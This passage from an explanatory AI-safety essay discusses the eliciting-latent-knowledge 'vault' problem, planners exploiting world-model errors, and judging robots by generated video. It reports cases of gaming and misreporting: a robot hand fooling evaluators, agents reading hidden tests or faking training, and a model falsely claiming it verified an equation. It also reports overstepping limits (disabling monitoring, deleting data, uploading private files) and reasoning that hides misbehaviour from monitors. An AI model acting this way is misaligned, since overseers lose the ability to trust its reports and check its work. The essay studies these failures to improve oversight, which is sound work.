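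Researchers have also tried other ways of getting the same information. *MechELK* (2026) uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's activations down into separate features, and its tests include quirky models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows, whereas earlier methods train a separate network to interpret the activations. Such a persona would be a kind of reporter, so it too could learn to give the answers people expect.

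### Training with evaluators of different quality

Designers can also try to change what a model aims for in its answers, instead of reading its activations. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a method that tells the model during training how reliable each evaluator is, then asks for answers that would satisfy a better one. The paper reports two small experiments that test whether a model can generalise to an evaluator not seen in training. Neither experiment involves tampering.

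In one experiment, researchers trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. They then asked it to write under the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. An automated grader judged 64.8% of its responses even-handed, against 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. A model trained with randomly assigned labels scored 49.4%, so the gain did not come from the extra text in the prompt. But the original model scored 82.0% before any training on slanted articles, so the labels prevented only part of the damage from the biased data. The grader and the model that wrote the training articles came from the same family, which may have affected the scores.

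The other experiment used one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model said whether it was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and *s* points for accepting it, where *s* measured the evaluator's leniency. During training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the model saw its value in a label. At the end, the researchers gave the model the label for *s* = 0, a strict evaluator that had not appeared in training.

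Models trained with these labels accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels. Their overall accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. Results varied across the nine training runs. Six learned to respond strongly to the label, and the other three kept agreeing with the user.

The test was also fairly similar to training. Whenever *s* was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already brought a higher reward than accepting it, so training favoured honest answers under many of the labels. The experiment on sums does not test the case in the vault, where the model might never have been rewarded for a correct answer about a perfectly hidden theft.

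### Planning errors in learned world models

The experiments so far concern language models that judge text. Robot planners are more like the system in the vault because they choose actions based on predicted results, but their best-documented failures are prediction errors.

In the experiment by Tian and colleagues described earlier, longer searches made a planner more likely to choose plans that failed in the simulator. The planner's final plan failed on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, this failure rate was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six.

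The model's predicted scores barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones, with an AUROC of 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. This is unsurprising, since the planner had selected the plans for their predicted scores.

Tian and colleagues traced the worst errors to the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions changed by only one. The model learned from both and underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. After further training on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82.

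A remedy called the *round-trip check* leaves the world model unchanged. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total movement that would lead from one to the other. If this estimate does not match the actions in the plan, the check lowers the plan's score. The check raised success from 0.39 to 0.76. It did not significantly help the six combinations that had few such errors, and in one of them success fell from 0.67 to 0.52.

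A planner can also choose badly because its score measures the wrong thing. Many planners score a plan by how close its predicted latent state is to that of a goal image. In *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, Hu, Dubost and colleagues (2026) tested whether this distance reflects physical differences in LeWorldModel, a world model that learns to predict latent states directly from images. In a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the rank correlation between latent and physical distances was only 0.13 (1 would mean that both rank pairs of scenes in the same order). For DINO-WM, which uses a separately trained image encoder, it was 0.70.

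Probes could still accurately recover most of the physical state from LeWorldModel. Both can be true if, for example, a latent state has two numbers, one that depends on the lighting and ranges from −10 to 10, and one that depends on the block's position and ranges from −0.1 to 0.1. A probe can multiply the second number by 100 and read off the position exactly. But moving the block all the way across changes the squared distance by only 0.04, while a change in lighting can add 400, so the planner's score would mostly reflect the lighting.

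Hu and colleagues added a training term that makes distances between latent states follow physical distances. With one of their two search methods, average success rose on all five tasks, by 2.5 to 10.2 percentage points. Training that only made the physical state easier to decode helped less consistently. Likewise, a planner would not guard the diamond just because the diamond's location could be decoded from a latent state.

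Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, reproduced the correlation of 0.13 but interpret it differently. They found that latent distance rises quickly as the block moves and then levels off, so most pairs of scenes are about equally far apart. Among the closest 5% of pairs, the correlation was 0.41. Moving the block in one scene to its position in another accounted for 99% of the latent distance between the two. By this account, LeWorldModel's distance is a reasonable guide near the goal but a poor one far from it. They also show that an outsider can misdirect the planner by slightly altering an input image, though this is an attack on the planner rather than tampering by it.

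As explained earlier, carrying out a plan exposes a prediction error but not successful tampering:

| | Predicted picture | Picture afterwards | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Goal reached | Goal not reached | Goal not reached |
| Successful tampering | Goal reached | Goal reached | Goal not reached |

The remedies for planning errors would therefore miss tampering. The round-trip check looks for actions that don't fit the predicted states. If a planner correctly predicts that its arm will move a photograph in front of the lens, its actions fit the prediction and the plan passes. Tian and colleagues could count failed plans because the simulator recorded where the agent really was, but an owner who had only the camera would count this plan as a success.

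Better latent distances don't solve this either. Hu and colleagues prove that the planner picks the best of its candidate plans if its predictions are exact and latent distance is perfectly correlated with physical distance across those plans. A plan that covers the lens with a picture of the goal breaks the second condition, because its latent distance is zero no matter where the block is. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) also trains latent states to match measured physical states. That training needs reliable measurements, which a tampered sensor no longer provides.

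None of the three teams that studied these planners gave them a way to tamper with their cameras. Their results show how often planners exploit prediction errors and poor scores, but not how often one would tamper. Experimenters could test this directly by putting a movable screen with a picture of the goal in one of these simulated rooms and using the simulator to record whether the agent actually reached the goal. They could then make the goal gradually harder to reach and see when the planner starts choosing the screen instead, which is what ARC and its critics disagreed about.

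## Tampering seen in trained systems

The robot planners in those experiments could not tamper with their cameras. A simulated robot hand that OpenAI and DeepMind trained in 2017 could, although nobody designed its task to test for tampering.

### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the case. The training method was an early form of RLHF in which people compared pairs of video clips. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes it in full. In another task, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. Making the comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the agent practised for about 70 hours, so for most of its practice a reward function learned from the comparisons stood in for the person.

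A robot hand trained to grasp an object instead moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

This works because a picture records the direction of each point from the camera but not its distance. Where a point lands in the picture depends on x/z, its sideways position divided by its distance. Suppose the object is 100 cm from the camera and 20 cm to one side, which gives 0.2. A hand 80 cm away and 16 cm to the same side also gives 0.2, so the two overlap in the picture even though they are about 20 cm apart. A second camera at the side would show the gap.

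The evaluators had trouble judging depth, so the hovering hand misled them. When people prefer clips like these, the learned reward function gives hovering a high reward, and training produces more of it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

The hand resembles a thief's screen in front of the vault's camera. The camera worked normally and the picture looked good, so people approved it although the task wasn't done. The picture probably contained a clue, since in the example above the hand would look 25% larger than it would at the object's distance. A more careful judge could have noticed this, whereas in the hardest vault cases there is no difference in the footage to notice.

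The evaluators also judged recordings of what the hand had already done, not predictions of what it would do. The agent learned by trial and error which movements brought a reward, and it could learn this without representing whether the hand was holding the object. OpenAI gives the hand as an example and does not report how often training ended this way.

### Language-model agents that cheat on tasks

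Language-model agents often work on software tasks by writing and running code, and a program then scores the result. The score has the same role as the vault's camera, and the agent can sometimes access the files that the score depends on.

In October 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, released MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 tasks. In 103 cases, a model tried, unprompted, to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. In one of them, the agent had to speed up a script that trains a language model. It replaced the trained model with a link to an existing reference model, so no training took place. The agent wrote in a code comment that this guaranteed a minimal difference between the two. As with the fake diamond, the object in the right place would pass inspection but was not what the owner had asked for.

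Not all 103 cases involve tampering. In one, the rules forbade training on hand-written answers, but the agent wrote some and trained on them anyway. This breaks the rules, but the score may still correctly measure the resulting model. METR does not report how many cases involve altered tests or scores. It also warns against reading the frequencies as base rates, because it found many of the cases by searching for suspicious words and unusual scores. The dataset also includes 1,505 runs that METR set up to show bad behaviour.

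METR then asked language models to spot the bad runs. The best models caught 80% to 90% of them, with false alarms on 5% of honest runs. If 100 of 10,000 runs were bad, there would be 80 to 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Seeing the agent's written reasoning made little difference for this kind of cheating. METR suspects this is because the evidence is in the code. The vault's owner could not find such evidence in the planner's commands, because they cannot understand them.

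In June 2026, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. In both examples, the model read the answers without changing the tests, so the scoring program worked correctly but no longer measured the intended skill.

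METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. If METR discarded the runs with cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an extremely wide margin of error. METR does not consider any of these figures robust.

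A case from inside OpenAI is closer to a doctored reading. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on the model, says GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation. According to OpenAI's summary, the model knew it had not. When someone challenged it, the model found that its script assigned the known target value and that the integral had never produced that value.

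In this case, unlike that of the robot hand, there is some evidence that the model represented the truth. OpenAI's monitor checks the model's reasoning for misbehaviour. The deception was also easier to expose than a theft hidden by a perfect camera image, because anyone could open the script and see where the number came from.

OpenAI estimated how common such behaviour is by replaying parts of its employees' coding sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. These actions include disabling monitoring systems, deleting data and uploading private files, so the rates do not measure tampering specifically. OpenAI says the absolute rates were low.

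OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour roughly half as many times as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so part of the drop could be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. However, OpenAI's other tests also found Astra better at respecting restrictions.

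METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR selected 18 of the cases from more than 100 solutions in its own evaluations that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, mostly Anthropic's safety reports, and AI companies shared the other two anonymously.

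In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and used some deception. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But the catalogue can only include incidents that someone noticed and reported, so any log tampering that went unnoticed would be missing from it.

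These cases show that training or pressure to finish a task can lead agents to cheat, make false reports, and sometimes tamper. They don't show a planner whose world model represented the tampering while its overseers approved the predicted picture. Unlike the vault's planner, these agents did not choose among explicit predictions of what a camera or a test would show, and nobody approved such a prediction before they acted.

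The causes are also uncertain. METR believes the prompts and the wording of the task affect how often models cheat. OpenAI suspects GPT-5.6 Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible and found that instructions to keep going could make the problem worse.

### Judging robots by generated video

Robotics researchers already use part of the vault's arrangement. They generate video of what a robot would do, then ask people or a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text, whether the robot succeeded. They mostly do this to compare robot policies without testing each one on real hardware.

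*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) is a clear example. The policy selects movements based on the current picture, a version of the video generator Veo 2 predicts the next pictures, and the policy continues from those. People watch the resulting eight-second video and mark it as a success or a failure.

The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The success rates predicted from the videos ranked the policies accurately but were lower than the real ones. In a further test, the team changed the background, added toys as distractions, or asked the strongest policy to handle unfamiliar objects. Across these changes, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86. The study included more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

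Generated video can also expose dangerous behaviour before anyone gets hurt. When the team told the policy to grab a red block quickly, the video showed the gripper touching a person's hand. The team then repeated the scene with real props and saw the same behaviour.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human judges with GPT-4o, a 2024 vision-language model from OpenAI. It generated 4,186 30-second videos of eight policies and compared GPT-4o's scores with a leaderboard based on real robots. Earlier, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) also used a vision-language model as the judge. *RoboScape* (2025) and *DreamTrue* (2026) used human judges and took the true outcomes from a conventional simulator, which records directly whether the robot succeeded.

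| Work | Judge of the generated video | Source of the true outcomes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quevedo and colleagues | Vision-language model | Real robots | Preserves the relative rankings |
| *RoboScape* | People | Simulator | Correlation of success rates 0.953 |
| *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* | People | Real robots | Accurate rankings, but success rates too low |
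| Jeon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Real robots | Correlation of scores 0.989 |
| *DreamTrue* | People | Simulator | Rank correlation 0.937, average error 7.08 percentage points |

Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. If three policies really succeed 40%, 60% and 80% of the time and the videos show 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is a perfect 1. Mei and colleagues note that predicted and real rates do not always match, but consider the results valuable for ranking policies. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) likewise uses the correlation between real and predicted success as its main measure of a good evaluator. The vault's owner, however, needs to know whether one particular plan will keep the diamond safe, and can't rely on mistakes about individual videos cancelling out as they can in an average.

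Some of the mistakes closely resemble the robot hand's trick. *DreamTrue* found that other world models often showed a completed task when the grasp had failed. A line fitted to those models' results gives a predicted success rate of about 18% for a policy that actually succeeds 10% of the time. The improved model reduced the average error from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. However, these are forecasting errors, and a camera on the real robot would show that the grasp had failed.

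Judges may also be told to overlook strange images. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that picks up the right object, but the object then disappears because of an error in the video model. A pass-or-fail judge would count this as the robot's failure. They therefore had GPT-4o look for such errors in the view from the robot's wrist, judge progress from two fixed cameras, and give a score from 0 to 5 that credits what the robot achieved before the error. This raised the rank correlation with the leaderboard from 0.922 to 0.970. The method is a sensible way to compare policies, but a judge that attributes every oddity to the video model could also overlook one caused by tampering.

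Generated video is most useful where real tests are impractical, but it is also hardest to check in those settings. Jeon and colleagues edited ordinary scenes to look like eight difficult places, including a nuclear facility and a mine tunnel. The robots' scores in the edited scenes still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. Because the leaderboard comes from the original scenes, this shows that the ranking stayed similar but doesn't establish how the robots would perform in a real mine.

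### Training on the judge's approval

Comparing existing policies is a weak test of the judge, because nobody has trained those policies to score well on generated video. The vault's owner could trust a normal picture from a random plan, but not from a plan chosen for its picture. Likewise, a high score is less trustworthy when the policy was trained to get one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, points out that an evaluator that works on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the video model.

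*World-Gymnast* (2026) is closer to the vault example because it uses the judge's scores to train robot policies. The policy practises inside a video world model. GPT-4o scores each generated video 0 or 1, and that score is the reward for reinforcement learning. To save computation, GPT-4o receives only every third frame. The instructions to GPT-4o include a warning that the video may contain errors.

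This training rewards behaviour whose predicted video looks successful, and the vault's planner searches for the same thing. Unlike the planner, the trained policy acts without comparing the predicted results of several plans. If it learned movements that failed at the task and looked successful only in the predicted video, that would be model exploitation. For sensor tampering, the failed movements would also have to look successful in the real camera's video, as the 2017 hand's did.

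The GPT-4o judge in *RoboWorld* and the people who judged the Veo videos both worked from pictures. The Veo team describes no check of the video model's latent states. The team does show four camera views together, which would make the trick with the hand much harder, but more views do not reveal what the model represents beyond the picture.

*World-VLA-Loop* (2026) is a partial exception because its world model produces a numerical reward alongside the video. The researchers count a reward above 0.9 as a success and compare this verdict with the true outcome. They do the same with a verdict based on the final frames. In principle, the reward could draw on information in the latent state that the video doesn't show. But, as with the two reporters, tests in which the video shows the outcome correctly can't establish whether the reward uses such information. Finding out would require tasks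 where the video shows success but the robot has failed.
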